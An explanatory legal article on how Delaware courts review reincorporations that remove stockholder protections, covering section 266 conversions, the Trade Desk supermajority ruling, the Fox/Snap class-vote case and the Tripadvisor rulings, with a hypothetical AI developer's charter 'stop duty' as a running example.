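# Court Review of Reincorporations That Remove Stockholder Protections After Maffei v. Palkon

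## What reincorporation changes and how Delaware courts review it

Reincorporation, or redomestication, changes the state or country whose corporate law governs a company. The company need not move any offices or employees. Tripadvisor, the travel website, is headquartered in Massachusetts, and its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor, is headquartered in Colorado. Both were Delaware corporations when their boards decided in 2023 to convert them into Nevada corporations. Reincorporation replaces the law on how much power directors hold and when stockholders can sue them, and it usually replaces the company's founding document too.

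Reincorporations usually start from Delaware because so many large companies are incorporated there. *Is "DExit" real?*, by Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers, puts the figure at about 67% of the Fortune 500. Delaware has attracted companies with its extensive case law and its specialized trial court, the Court of Chancery, where judges decide corporate disputes without juries. Appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court, whose leading decision on leaving the state is *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025). That case arose from Tripadvisor's move and concerned directors and a dominant stockholder who would become harder to sue. The court left open how to review a move that removes voting rights or other protections from a company's founding document.

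### Charters, boards, controllers and duties

That founding document is the charter, formally called the "certificate of incorporation" in Delaware. The founders file it with the state. It ranks above the company's bylaws, sets out the classes of stock and their votes, and can limit what the company may do. Stockholders elect a board of directors, which runs the business or oversees the managers who do. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice guide for lawyers, treats it as a cardinal precept that directors, not stockholders, manage the company, even though the stockholders' money is at risk.

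Fiduciary duties address that imbalance. Will (2026), in *Back to Basics*, a speech by a sitting judge of the Court of Chancery, summarizes them as "Be faithful. Be informed." The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company and its stockholders. The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision, not how well it turns out, and courts generally find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, adds that loyalty begins with making sure that the corporation acts consistently with its charter. Directors who knowingly ignore a charter term, such as a stockholder protection, therefore have a loyalty problem, however strong the business case for ignoring it.

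Ordinary stockholders may vote purely in their own interest, but a controller, meaning a stockholder with enough votes or influence to decide what the company does, owes duties to the other stockholders that sometimes limit how it may vote. A stockholder can have control with a modest financial stake. Gregory Maffei held shares carrying 43% of the votes in Liberty TripAdvisor, which in turn held 56% of the votes in Tripadvisor but only about 21% of the economic interest. Amendments to the Delaware statute in 2025 narrowed the definition of a controller, so that a stockholder without a majority now needs both practical control and at least a third of the voting power to qualify.

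Lawyers call all of these relationships a company's internal affairs. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to them wherever the company does business. That law governs disputes over who may vote on a charter change, for example, or what a director owes a stockholder. Courts follow this rule for a practical reason, because a company with stockholders in fifty states could not hold one board election under fifty sets of rules. The doctrine does not cover employment, consumer or environmental law, which binds a company where it operates and still applies after the company changes its legal home.

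Under the Delaware Code, a conversion out of the state also does not change the law that applies to matters arising before the conversion, but this rule does not cover later events. In a 2020 ruling on a different Nevada move, the Court of Chancery observed that if the feared scheme ever came about, the people responsible would "owe duties to a Nevada corporation and its stockholders". The Supreme Court's opinion in *Maffei v. Palkon* quotes that ruling in a footnote.

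### How a conversion works

Corporations usually leave Delaware by converting under section 266 of the state's General Corporation Law. The board first adopts a resolution that approves the conversion, names the kind of entity the company will become and recommends that stockholders vote for the conversion. The board may also adopt a plan of conversion and can attach to it the new charter, which will govern the company's internal affairs afterward.

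The company must then give every stockholder, including holders of nonvoting stock, at least 20 days' notice of a meeting. Section 266 requires approval by a majority of the outstanding shares entitled to vote, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against the move. Some charters require a larger vote. If the vote succeeds, the company files a certificate of conversion with Delaware's Secretary of State and files its new charter and any other required documents in the new state. When the certificate takes effect, the company ceases to exist as a Delaware corporation and the new charter is in force. Tripadvisor's directors first discussed leaving in November 2022 and approved the conversion in March 2023, and its stockholders approved it that June.

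Under Delaware law, a company that converts continues as the same entity, without dissolving, and keeps its property, contracts and debts. Section 266 preserves the rights of creditors "unimpaired", and the departing company must agree to accept service in Delaware of lawsuits over obligations that arose while it was a Delaware corporation. The statute does not expressly preserve the terms of the stockholders' old charter. It allows the conversion to exchange their shares for shares in the converted company, and the new charter determines the rights attached to those shares.

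Some changes come automatically because the new state's statutes apply and different judges will hear stockholder suits. The best-known change is to directors' exposure to liability. Tripadvisor told its stockholders that after the move a director or officer would be liable for disloyalty only in cases of intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Stockholders may also have a narrower right to inspect company records. In Texas, an inspection demand no longer covers most emails and text messages. Texas also lets a corporation require a minimum holding of up to 3% of the stock before anyone can sue on the company's behalf.

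The lawyers who draft the new charter choose whether its terms change. They can keep every clause of the old charter, subject to the new state's law, or leave some out. In the Tripadvisor case, the Court of Chancery sorted stockholders' rights into economic, litigation and governance rights. Litigation rights, meaning the right to sue fiduciaries for breach of duty, mostly change with the state of incorporation. Governance rights, meaning the rights to vote, elect directors and block changes, are the most exposed to redrafting.

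Founders and investors often try to protect such rights by entrenching them in the charter, which means that the company can amend them only with more than an ordinary majority, or with the consent of a particular class or holder. For example, a charter might let the holders of Class B stock elect three of seven directors, and require two thirds of the Class B shares to approve any amendment of that clause. Without that approval, the other stockholders could not delete the clause by amendment even if they held 90% of the votes.

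A charter can also contain promises about the company's conduct, such as a stop duty, which obliges an AI developer to halt training or deployment when a stated condition is met. For example, a stop duty might require the company to suspend deployment of a model if an outside evaluator finds that it can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help, until the evaluator withdraws the finding. Delaware law leaves room for such commitments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a stockholder wanted Meta's directors to weigh harm to the wider economy. The Court of Chancery declined to rewrite fiduciary duty to require this, but noted that Delaware's governance model is flexible and that a company's charter can limit its purposes or powers.

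A stop duty without entrenchment is fairly weak, since the board and an ordinary majority of stockholders can remove it by amendment. Entrenchment makes it stronger, at least against amendment. A conversion can also remove the duty, without amending the clause, by replacing the document that contains it.

### How many companies leave

Departures from Delaware were rare until recently. The press now calls them "DExit" and dates the trend from January 2024, when the Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, which then moved to Texas. Jetley and Mulford (2025) concluded in *DExit* that the data seemed to support the reports of a trend. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026), which updates that study, found that Delaware had a net loss of 11 large public companies from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2025, after a net gain of four in the previous two years.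 *DExit One Year Later* (May 2026), by Foley & Lardner, a law firm whose partners worked on Texas's new corporate statute, used a wider count. It found that about 49 Delaware public companies asked their stockholders to vote on a move between January 2024 and March 2026, compared with a handful a year from 2020 to 2023. In June 2026, Dell Technologies' stockholders approved a move to Texas with 97% in favor (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*).

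Delaware's share of companies going public also fell, to just under 62% in 2025 from over 80% in the three years before, according to *DExit* (2026), a February post on a blog for corporate lawyers. The same blog's *IPOs* (2026) counts 200 newly public companies in the first half of 2026, of which only 57 were from Delaware and 109 were from the Cayman Islands. These figures are weak evidence of where operating companies prefer to incorporate, because 112 of the 200 were shell companies that raise money first and look for a business to buy afterwards.

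Others see no exodus. ArentFox Schiff's *The 'DExit' That Never Happened* reports that Delaware had 30% more incorporations in 2025 than in 2024, though it notes that these data do not track companies that left. Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, in *The State of US Reincorporations*, found that a widespread departure "has yet to materialize". The exits are also a tiny fraction of the more than 2.1 million active Delaware entities that Hoggatt and colleagues cite. *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* notes that private companies are the great majority of Delaware corporations and provide about two thirds of the state's revenue from chartering corporations, so a count of public companies' moves leaves out most Delaware corporations.

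The two camps are mostly counting different things, so both counts can be right. Delaware is in no danger of losing most of its companies. But Foley & Lardner also found that the companies proposing to leave were mainly founder-led or controlled technology businesses, including AI companies, and moving is now an ordinary option for companies like these.

### The three standards of review

A conversion that follows the steps in section 266 can still be challenged, because Delaware courts also ask whether the people who used a legal power did so consistently with their fiduciary duties. The Tripadvisor defendants argued that compliance with the statute should end the case, and the Court of Chancery disagreed. Will describes this second inquiry, which lawyers call equity, as a guard against fiduciaries who follow the wording of a rule to get around its purpose.

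How closely a Delaware court examines directors' decisions depends on which of three standards of review it applies. The Court of Chancery distinguished the standard of review from the standard of conduct in *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2013). The standard of conduct is that directors should be loyal and careful. The standard of review is the test a court applies when someone alleges that they were not, and it is always more forgiving.

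The business judgment rule is the default standard of review. A court presumes that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A stockholder who sues must allege, and later prove, facts that rebut the presumption, typically that a majority of the board had a personal stake in the decision or that the directors were grossly negligent. Otherwise, the decision stands if it could have had any rational business purpose. Will defends this deference, arguing that judges are legal experts with no training in running a business, and that directors would stop taking risks if they faced a lawsuit over every one that failed.

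Enhanced scrutiny is the intermediate standard of review. It applies when directors defend against a takeover, interfere with a stockholder vote, or sell control of the company, which are recurring situations in which even independent directors may be influenced by their own interests. The directors bear the burden of showing that they acted reasonably and for a proper purpose. In takeover cases, this has meant showing that they had reasonable grounds for seeing a threat and responded in proportion to it, as the Delaware Supreme Court recounts in *Coster v. UIP* (2023).

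Entire fairness is the strictest standard. It applies when the directors who made the decision did not include a disinterested and independent majority, or when a controller gets a non-ratable benefit, meaning something valuable that the other stockholders do not share in proportion. The defendants must then prove that the transaction was fair, and the court weighs fair dealing and fair price together. Fair dealing covers the process, including who started the transaction, how the defendants timed and negotiated it, what they disclosed and who approved it. Fair price covers the economics. The transaction need not be perfect, and defendants sometimes win. They can also avoid the standard by getting certain approvals from disinterested directors or stockholders, under rules that the legislature rewrote in 2025.

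If a conversion eliminated the three Class B board seats in the example above, a saving on Delaware's annual franchise tax might be enough to justify the whole move under the business judgment rule. Under enhanced scrutiny, the board would have to explain why saving tax required removing those seats, which would be much harder. Under entire fairness, the defendants would have to prove that the Class B holders got a fair process and fair terms, presumably including something of value for what they lost.

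The choice of standard often decides the case well before trial. Defendants usually begin with a motion to dismiss, which the judge decides on the allegations alone. Under the business judgment rule, a complaint fails at that point if it doesn't adequately allege conflict, bad faith or gross negligence. Under enhanced scrutiny or entire fairness, the defendants generally need evidence to meet their burden, and they can't yet present any. In a case about Limelight Networks, stockholders challenged provisions that the board had negotiated, including a bar on transferring shares to activist investors. The Court of Chancery held that enhanced scrutiny applied and denied the motion to dismiss because the defendants had not argued that they could satisfy that standard. In March 2023, Liberty TripAdvisor's managers told its directors that the difficulty of winning entire fairness cases early was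 one reason to leave Delaware. In the suit that followed, the Court of Chancery applied entire fairness and let the case go forward, but the Supreme Court reversed after deciding that the business judgment rule applied.

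## Finding out which vote the move needs

The first thing to establish about a proposed move is the vote it requires, because a conversion without that vote is invalid whatever the directors' motives were. The Delaware statute sets a minimum, and the company's charter can raise it.

### The statutory vote

The majority vote in section 266 dates from 2022. Before then, a conversion needed the approval of every outstanding share, voting or nonvoting, so the holder of a single nonvoting share could block it. A public company with thousands of stockholders could never have met that requirement in practice. Companies that wanted to leave Delaware usually merged into a shell company they had set up in the new state, which generally took only a majority vote. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 273* (2022) replaced unanimity with a majority of the shares entitled to vote, for any conversion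 that a board approved on or after August 1, 2022. Tripadvisor's directors began to discuss leaving about three months after that date.

The majority rule is still in force. The legislature amended the corporation law again in 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to only three sections, on charter amendments, dissolution and the revival of lapsed charters.

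Before August 2022, an investor who wanted a veto over a move had little reason to mention conversions in the charter, since any stockholder could already block one. The charter needed to restrict only mergers. The 2022 law added a rule for companies incorporated before August 1, 2022. Under section 266(k) of the Delaware Code, any provision in such a company's charter that "restricts, conditions or prohibits" a merger also applies to a conversion, unless the charter expressly provides otherwise. The rule also covers voting trusts and written agreements between the company and its stockholders that were in effect by that date.

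Suppose a company founded in 2019 has a charter that requires its preferred stockholders to consent to any merger but does not mention conversions. Under section 266(k), those stockholders can veto a conversion too. The section would not apply to a company founded in 2023 with the same clause, so its preferred stockholders might not have that veto.

### Appraisal for stockholders who object

The 2022 law also gave some dissenting stockholders a right to appraisal, a proceeding in which the Court of Chancery sets the fair value of their shares and orders the company to pay it. To qualify, a stockholder must not vote for the conversion, must send the company a written demand before the vote, and must keep the shares until the conversion takes effect. Voting against the conversion does not count as a demand. The company or a qualifying stockholder has 120 days from the effective date to file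 a petition.

The court must exclude from its valuation "any element of value arising from the accomplishment or expectation" of the conversion. A stockholder could therefore argue that the court should value the shares as if they still carried the old charter's protections, although a voting right or a veto would be hard to price.

Stockholders in public companies usually don't have appraisal rights. The statute denies these rights for shares that trade on a national securities exchange or have more than 2,000 holders of record, if the holders receive only stock in the converted corporation or in another widely held one, plus cash for fractional shares. An ordinary reincorporation meets that condition because each old share becomes a share in the same company under its new law. Stockholders in private companies generally have appraisal rights, and a company can also grant them in its charter.

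Appraisal leaves the conversion in place. If some investors bought shares in an AI developer partly because of its stop duty, they could be paid for their shares through appraisal, but the developer would still be free of the duty. Many appraisal demands could make the move too expensive for a private company that is short of cash, but one with enough cash could pay and go ahead.

### The Trade Desk's two-thirds clause

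Public stockholders who want to stop a move therefore depend mostly on the vote, and many charters seem to require a larger vote than the statute does. The leading case on whether that larger vote applies to a move is *Gunderson v. Trade Desk, Inc.*, which the Court of Chancery decided on November 6, 2024.

The Trade Desk is a digital advertising company. Its Class A stock carried one vote per share and its Class B stock carried ten. Jeff Green, its co-founder and chief executive, held shares of both classes that gave him about 49% of the votes, and the company acknowledged that he controlled it. Article X of the charter required approval from holders of two thirds of the outstanding voting power to amend or repeal any of five articles, including Article X itself, or to adopt a provision inconsistent with them.

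On September 20, 2024, the board approved a conversion into a Nevada corporation, and the company called a stockholder meeting for November 14. It told stockholders that the move needed only a majority vote. Stephen Gunderson, a stockholder, sued to block the vote. He argued that the conversion needed a two-thirds vote because the new Nevada charter would be inconsistent with several of the protected articles, and that the company had misinformed stockholders about the vote required.

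The difference between the two thresholds was large because Green already held 49% of the votes. Green needed about 2% of the other stockholders' votes to reach a majority and about 35% to reach two thirds. Votes not cast had the same effect as votes against the move.

The same calculation works for any large holder. A holder with a share *h* of the votes needs a fraction (*t* − *h*) / (1 − *h*) of everyone else's votes to reach a threshold *t*. The table gives this fraction for Green, the two holdings in the Tripadvisor case, and a hypothetical founder with 20%.

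| Largest holder | Share of all votes | Share of the others' votes needed for a majority | Share needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical founder | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| Maffei in Liberty TripAdvisor | 43% | 12% | 42% |
| Green in The Trade Desk | 49% | 2% | 35% |
| Liberty TripAdvisor in Tripadvisor | 56% | none | 24% |

These figures slightly understate the difficulty for the holder, because some stockholders never vote. If a fifth of the others' votes had not been cast, Green would have needed about 43% of the rest to reach two thirds, but still only about 2.5% to reach a majority.

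Eight days before the meeting, Vice Chancellor Paul Fioravanti ruled for the company, holding that the conversion needed only a majority vote and that Article X did not apply to it. Trade Desk has since become a Nevada corporation, as the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) noted in a separate case about the company.

### Independent legal significance

The ruling rests on the doctrine of independent legal significance, which is almost a century old. Under this doctrine, an action that complies with one section of the corporation statute is valid even if the company could not have reached the same result under another section. The sections have equal standing, and a company may choose whichever one suits it.

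The statute gives a company several ways to end up with a different charter. It can amend the old one under section 242, merge with another company under section 251, or convert under section 266. Each section has its own procedure and vote. Trade Desk had chosen section 266, so the court started from the majority vote that section requires and did not test the conversion against the rules for amendments.

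The charter could still have raised the vote, so the court next had to decide what Article X covered. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules No Supermajority for Nevada Reincorporation* (2024) sets out the court's reasoning. Article X applied when the company amended or repealed the protected articles, or adopted an inconsistent provision "of this Restated Certificate", meaning the Delaware charter. A company does those things under section 242. A conversion is a different formal act, and the Nevada charter would not be a continuation of the Delaware one. On this reading, Trade Desk was replacing its Delaware charter altogether, not adopting a provision of it that conflicted with Article X.

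Two older merger cases supported this reading, as Weinstein, Richter and Epstein explain in *Supermajority Requirement Inapplicable in the Context of a Reincorporation to Nevada*. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Court of Chancery let a merger go ahead without a separate vote of the preferred stockholders, even though an amendment that hurt them in the same way would have required one. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the preferred stockholders did get a vote on a merger, because their charter gave them a vote on any amendment or repeal "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", words that the *Warner* charter lacked.

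The *Avatex* court also made the rule clear for future drafters. A clause that covers only amendment, alteration or repeal gives no vote on a merger, and a clause with the extra words does. Troutman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Proposed Conversion Did Not Trigger a Blocking Right* (2025) notes that the law presumes drafters of Delaware charters know the doctrine. Fioravanti therefore treated the missing words in Article X as a deliberate choice. Other parts of Trade Desk's charter strengthened that inference because they expressly addressed the voting rights of Class A and Class B stock in a merger, which showed that the drafters knew how to mention a transaction other than an amendment.

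The rule for older charters would probably not have changed the result. Trade Desk dates from 2009, so section 266(k) extended any merger restrictions in its charter to conversions. But under *Warner* and *Avatex*, a clause like Article X does not restrict mergers, so section 266(k) would not extend it to conversions.

### The objection that the move repeals the charter anyway

Gunderson asked the court to look at what the conversion would do, regardless of what the company called it. A stockholder who reads that certain articles can be repealed only by a two-thirds vote will reasonably conclude that a bare majority can't remove them. But if a majority approved the conversion, those articles would no longer bind the company.

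Article X's two-thirds requirement also applied to amending Article X itself, so a majority could not first delete the requirement and then delete the other protected articles. A conversion makes that precaution useless. In principle, a majority could move the company to Nevada under a charter without the protected articles and later move it back to Delaware under a new charter that also lacked them.

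Fioravanti replied that "the entire field of corporation law has largely to do with formality", and that formality is useful to investors as well as to companies. People planning a transaction need to know in advance which vote it requires. If courts asked in each case whether a transaction was equivalent to some other one, nobody could be sure of the required vote until a judge had ruled. Jenkins (2024), in *Chancery Applies "Independent Legal Significance" Doctrine to Nevada Reincorporation Vote*, quotes the opinion's rejection of any such "open-ended inquiry". Formality also puts little burden on drafters, who only have to add a few words that the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed in 1998.

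The claim that the drafters left those words out on purpose is more debatable. Trade Desk went public in 2016, when a conversion still needed unanimous approval, so its drafters had no reason to guard against one, and the charter's silence about conversions is very little evidence of intent. But a majority could already approve a merger in 2016, and a merger into a Nevada shell company would have removed the protected articles just as thoroughly. The *Avatex* wording, which Trade Desk's charter lacked, would have guarded against such a merger, and its last two words, "or otherwise", might well have covered conversions too. The court's inference is therefore reasonable, though it attributes a choice to investors, many of whom bought shares on an exchange and never negotiated the wording.

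Weinstein and colleagues observed that Tesla's charter had a similar amendment clause, and that *Gunderson* boded well for Tesla in a pending challenge to its own majority vote to move to Texas. Dechert said the decision removed "a significant hurdle" for companies with such clauses. Because *Gunderson* is a trial court decision, the Delaware Supreme Court could in theory take a different view of conversions, but it would have to explain why they differ from the merger in *Avatex*.

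Stockholders who lose the argument over which vote is required can still sue for breach of fiduciary duty, because independent legal significance concerns only legal authority. Gunderson had also challenged the fairness of the conversion, and Fioravanti left those claims for later. The practical loss is still serious, because if a two-thirds clause had applied, the other stockholders could have stopped the move by voting no or not voting. Without it, they have to persuade a judge that the directors or the controller acted wrongly.

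### Class votes and the Fox and Snap ruling

Delaware law also gives stockholders a veto that does not depend on how a supermajority clause is drafted. Under section 242(b)(2), the holders of a class of stock vote separately on a charter amendment that would adversely "alter or change the powers, preferences, or special rights" of that class, even if their shares normally carry no votes. A controller with 90% of the ordinary votes can still lose this class vote.

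The Delaware Supreme Court read this protection narrowly in January 2024. Fox Corporation and Snap had each amended their charters in 2022 so that stockholders could no longer recover damages from officers for certain breaches of the duty of care. At both companies, Class A shares generally had no votes, and the holders of other classes approved the change without a Class A vote. Class A stockholders sued, arguing that every stockholder has three basic powers, to vote, to sell and to sue, and that the amendments had reduced their power to sue.

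The Court of Chancery saw "a lot to be said" for this argument as a matter of plain English, but followed older precedents and ruled for the companies. The Supreme Court affirmed. Seitz (2024) wrote for the court in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* that the statute protects only the powers, preferences and special rights that the charter expresses for a class, including the default terms that the corporation statute adds to every charter. The ability to sue officers comes with owning stock in general, not Class A in particular, so Class A had no separate vote on losing it.

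One of the precedents, *Hartford Accident & Indemnity Co. v. W.S. Dickey Clay* (1942), shows how much a change can harm a class without entitling it to a class vote. The company wanted to authorize more class A stock. Its common stockholders could receive no dividends until it had retired all the class A stock, so authorizing more meant a longer wait. Holders of most of the common stock voted against the change, but the court held that they had no right to a class vote because the change worsened their position relative to the other class without altering the distinctive features of their own shares.

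Under this test, the right of Class B holders to elect three of a company's seven directors is clearly a special right of the class, so they would get a separate vote on an amendment that abolished those seats. But a stop duty binds the whole company and benefits every stockholder in the same way, along with many people who own no stock. An amendment that deleted it would probably not trigger a class vote, unless the charter gave a particular class the power to enforce or waive the duty.

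Even the Class B holders may not get a separate vote when the company converts. The class vote in section 242(b)(2) applies to a "proposed amendment", and section 266 contains no equivalent. *Warner* held that a merger did not trigger the class vote that an amendment would have required, and *Gunderson* applied the same logic to a conversion. A clause that protects the Class B seats only against amendment has the same weakness as Article X, because the other stockholders could approve, by an ordinary majority, a conversion with a new charter that has no Class B seats.

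### Reading a charter for the required vote

A reader with the charter and the company's stockholder list can usually work out the required vote in the following order.

1. Find the date of incorporation. If it is before August 1, 2022, read every restriction on mergers as a restriction on conversions too, unless the charter expressly provides otherwise. This includes any class's right to veto a merger.

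2. Search for the word "conversion", and also for "domestication", "transfer" and "continuance", which are the statute's terms for other ways of changing a company's legal home. A clause that names the planned route and sets a vote for it settles the matter.

3. Read each amendment clause to the end. If it covers only decisions to amend or repeal the charter, assume after *Gunderson* that a conversion needs an ordinary majority. If it continues with "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", stockholders have a much better claim to the larger vote, and a clause that adds conversions to that list leaves little to argue about.

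4. List the rights that belong to one class, such as board seats, and check whether the charter requires that class to approve a conversion. Do not count on section 242(b)(2) to supply the vote.

5. Ask for any voting trusts and investor agreements. These may contain vetoes that appear nowhere in the charter, and at companies incorporated before August 2022, restrictions on mergers in agreements from that period also extend to conversions.

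6. Add up the votes of the largest holder and everyone likely to side with that holder, and work out what fraction of the remaining votes they need. Base the calculation on all outstanding votes.

7. Check whether the stock is listed or has more than 2,000 record holders. If neither is true, dissenters probably have appraisal rights, but they must send a written demand before the vote.

8. Compare the result with the vote that the company has announced in its proxy statement, the document it sends to stockholders before the meeting. A stockholder who thinks that the announced vote is too low should sue before the meeting, as Gunderson did, while a court can still stop the conversion from taking effect.

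## The TripAdvisor rulings: is protection from future lawsuits a conflict of interest?

A court that hears a challenge to an approved reincorporation must choose a standard of review, and two Delaware courts chose different ones for Tripadvisor's move to Nevada. In *Palkon v. Maffei* (2024), Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery held on February 20 that entire fairness applied, because the move would make the directors and the controller harder to sue. On appeal, in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling on February 4 and applied the business judgment rule.

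### The companies, the controller and the vote

Gregory Maffei held 43% of the votes in Liberty TripAdvisor and controlled Tripadvisor through it. He was also Liberty TripAdvisor's chairman and chief executive and sat on Tripadvisor's board. Each company had one class of common stock with one vote per share and another with ten. Liberty TripAdvisor owned all of Tripadvisor's ten-vote shares, so it had 56% of the votes with a 21% economic interest. For their motion to dismiss, the defendants accepted that Maffei controlled both companies.

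Protection from lawsuits was prominent in what the managers told both boards. Tripadvisor's managers first listed stronger protection against personal liability in November 2022, along with Nevada's business courts and lower taxes. In February 2023 they told the directors that Nevada would apply its business judgment rule even to a deal with a controlling stockholder, whereas Delaware would apply entire fairness. The drawbacks they listed were that Nevada had less case law and less experienced judges, and that investors might see its law as less responsive to stockholders' rights.

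Liberty TripAdvisor's managers were blunter, telling the directors in March 2023 that recent Delaware decisions had "increasingly emboldened plaintiffs' law firms". Maffei also ran an affiliated company, Liberty Media. That company, its service companies and some of its portfolio companies had faced at least eight stockholder lawsuits in Delaware since 2012, five of them in the previous five years. The managers added that a Delaware company cannot eliminate directors' liability for disloyalty, and that insurers often argue that their policies don't cover it. They also warned that stockholders might sue over the move itself.

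Both companies gave their stockholders much the same reasons in the proxy statements. Assuming Maffei and Liberty TripAdvisor cast all their votes in favor, only 5.4% of the minority stockholders at Tripadvisor and 30.4% at Liberty TripAdvisor supported the moves. Both moves still passed because Maffei and Liberty TripAdvisor needed little or no outside support. Neither board had asked a committee of independent directors to approve the move or made it conditional on the minority's vote.

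Dennis Palkon, a Tripadvisor stockholder, and Herbert Williamson, a Liberty TripAdvisor stockholder, sued in April 2023, before the votes. The companies agreed not to complete the conversions while the case was pending.

### What counts as a non-ratable benefit

Both courts agreed that entire fairness would apply if the directors or Maffei received a non-ratable benefit from the move. A non-ratable benefit is one that stockholders don't share equally per share, such as a consulting contract that the company gives to its controller, unlike a dividend of $1 a share.

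A controller can receive a non-ratable benefit even when all stockholders nominally get the same terms. In *City of Dearborn v. Brookfield* (2024), for example, stockholders challenged a merger that would allegedly earn the controller $130 million in management fees. But a transaction doesn't provide a non-ratable benefit just because it leaves the controller better placed. In *Williams v. Geier* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to a charter amendment that gave long-term holders more votes per share. The amendment strengthened the controlling family's position in practice, but its terms were the same for everyone.

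The benefit must also be material. For a director, this means it must be large enough, given the director's own finances, that the director probably could not decide without being influenced by it. Earlier cases had stated this requirement most clearly for directors, but the Supreme Court agreed with Laster that it should also apply to Maffei.

From there the two courts disagreed at almost every step.

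| Question | Court of Chancery, 2024 | Supreme Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Is less exposure to future lawsuits a benefit? | Yes, at the stockholders' expense | Sometimes, but not automatically a non-ratable one |
| Was it material here? | The allegations support that inference | No, it was too speculative |
| Does it matter whether the claim or deal already exists? | No, only materiality matters | Yes, this weighs heavily in deciding materiality |
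| Could a court judge the fairness of the move? | Yes, and the share price could help measure any loss | The attempt would be unacceptably speculative on these facts |
| What does respect for other states' laws require? | The same test for any move with similar effects, even within Delaware | Caution about weighing one state's system against another's |

### The insurance analogy and its limits

The defendants argued that a fiduciary benefits only when a transaction removes liability for events that have already happened. Laster replied that this distinction would make Delaware law "piteously naive", and gave insurance as an example. Customers pay for a policy before any of the losses it covers have happened, because protection against future losses has value. If the insurer could tighten the conditions for a claim after selling the policy, the policy would be worth less to the customer and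 the insurer would have a better bargain, even before anyone suffered a loss.

In Laster's view, a change of law that makes it harder for stockholders to recover in a lawsuit takes value from them and gives it to the people they might have sued. Laster made the same point about dividends. If a company changed its shares so that only those held by directors would receive future dividends, the directors would gain immediately, even if the board had not yet declared a dividend.

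Delaware companies routinely protect their directors from future claims. They buy liability insurance, promise to pay directors' legal costs, and adopt exculpation clauses, which are charter provisions that bar damages for breaches of the duty of care. The Supreme Court did not deny that such protection can be valuable, but it was concerned that if every such measure were a non-ratable benefit, boards could not adopt any of them without facing entire fairness review. Delaware courts had never adopted so broad a rule. The court read the earlier cases as distinguishing protection against future claims from protection against claims over past conduct.

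These comparisons support the court only in part. A Delaware exculpation clause cannot cover disloyalty, the most important claim against a controller. Stockholders also usually approve such clauses, and Laster noted that no Delaware decision had directly addressed a clause whose beneficiaries also supplied the votes to pass it. Insurance gives stockholders a source of payment when they win, whereas a more lenient law can leave them without a claim.

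The court had partial answers to the first point. It had held in 2021 that Delaware's public policy allows insurance for breaches of loyalty, so protecting directors from the cost of disloyalty was not new. It also noted that Nevada's statute does not excuse every breach of loyalty.

### Why timing affected materiality

Laster thought that timing was a distraction and that the earlier cases were decided on materiality. The Supreme Court replied that timing is part of materiality. A simple calculation shows how the two are connected.

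Suppose a controller has a 10% chance of someday making a deal that would cost the controller $50 million in damages under Delaware law and nothing under Nevada law. A move to Nevada is then worth about $5 million on average. If the controller has already planned the deal and would certainly lose the lawsuit in Delaware, the move is worth the full $50 million, even though the liability still lies in the future.

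The Supreme Court held, without doing any such arithmetic, that the absence of any particular claim or planned transaction "weighs heavily against" finding the benefit material, and that the effect of Nevada law on unspecified future decisions was too speculative. In the example, the court would probably not treat the $5 million as material unless facts showed the deal was more than a possibility.

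This approach works less well for a controller who does many deals. Eight lawsuits between 2012 and early 2023 is about one every 17 months. Someone with that record can reasonably expect more lawsuits without knowing which deal will cause the next one. The Supreme Court repeated the count of eight in its account of the facts but did not discuss it in its analysis. The count is only rough evidence of Maffei's own exposure, though, because the lawsuits were spread over a group of companies and a lawsuit does not always end in a judgment against the defendant.

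The court also compared the case to disputes that are too hypothetical for a court to decide. In *Stroud v. Milliken Enterprises* (1989), it had refused to rule on a stockholder notice that the company had not yet put into effect. In the Tripadvisor case, however, the boards and stockholders had already approved the conversions. The plaintiffs said that the conversions would take away rights they already held, though the value of those rights remained uncertain.

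The case against the directors was weaker than the case against Maffei. A director of a large company who has never been sued may gain little from Nevada's rules. At oral argument, the plaintiffs' lawyer conceded that it was a "close call" whether the benefit alone would compromise a director. He relied mainly on the directors' statements that they were moving the company to get that benefit, which Laster had found sufficient at this stage. The Supreme Court emphasized that the directors had also considered the quality of the courts, the predictability of the law and investors' familiarity with it.

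### Whether a court could measure the loss

The defendants also asked how a court could apply entire fairness to a transaction that had no price. Laster answered that the test was whether minority stockholders received "the substantial equivalent in value" of what they had before, and that it had never depended on a price. Delaware courts had applied it when Trans World Airlines bought or leased aircraft from its controlling stockholder, and when a furniture company contracted to manage stores for another business. If Tripadvisor had been private, its stockholders would have had appraisal rights, so a court would have had to value their shares even if that was difficult.

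Laster proposed using the share price to measure the harm. Maffei's control and Tripadvisor's business would stay the same, so the market's reaction to the announcement should mostly reflect the change of law. Doubt about the vote should not distort that reaction much, because investors would have known that Liberty TripAdvisor had enough votes to approve the move alone. If a company worth $2 billion fell by 1% more than the market, its stockholders would have lost $20 million, and minority stockholders could claim their proportional share. Laster concluded that money would be an adequate remedy and refused to block the move.

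The Supreme Court doubted that anyone could isolate the effect of a change of law from everything else that moves a share price. It also objected to valuing litigation rights on their own, because stockholders in a Delaware company benefit from a whole system. That system includes the state's specialized judges, case law, lawyers, corporate filing office and process for amending the statute, all of which change over time. The court thought judges were poorly equipped to compare one state's system with another's and risked replacing the choices of directors and legislatures with their own.

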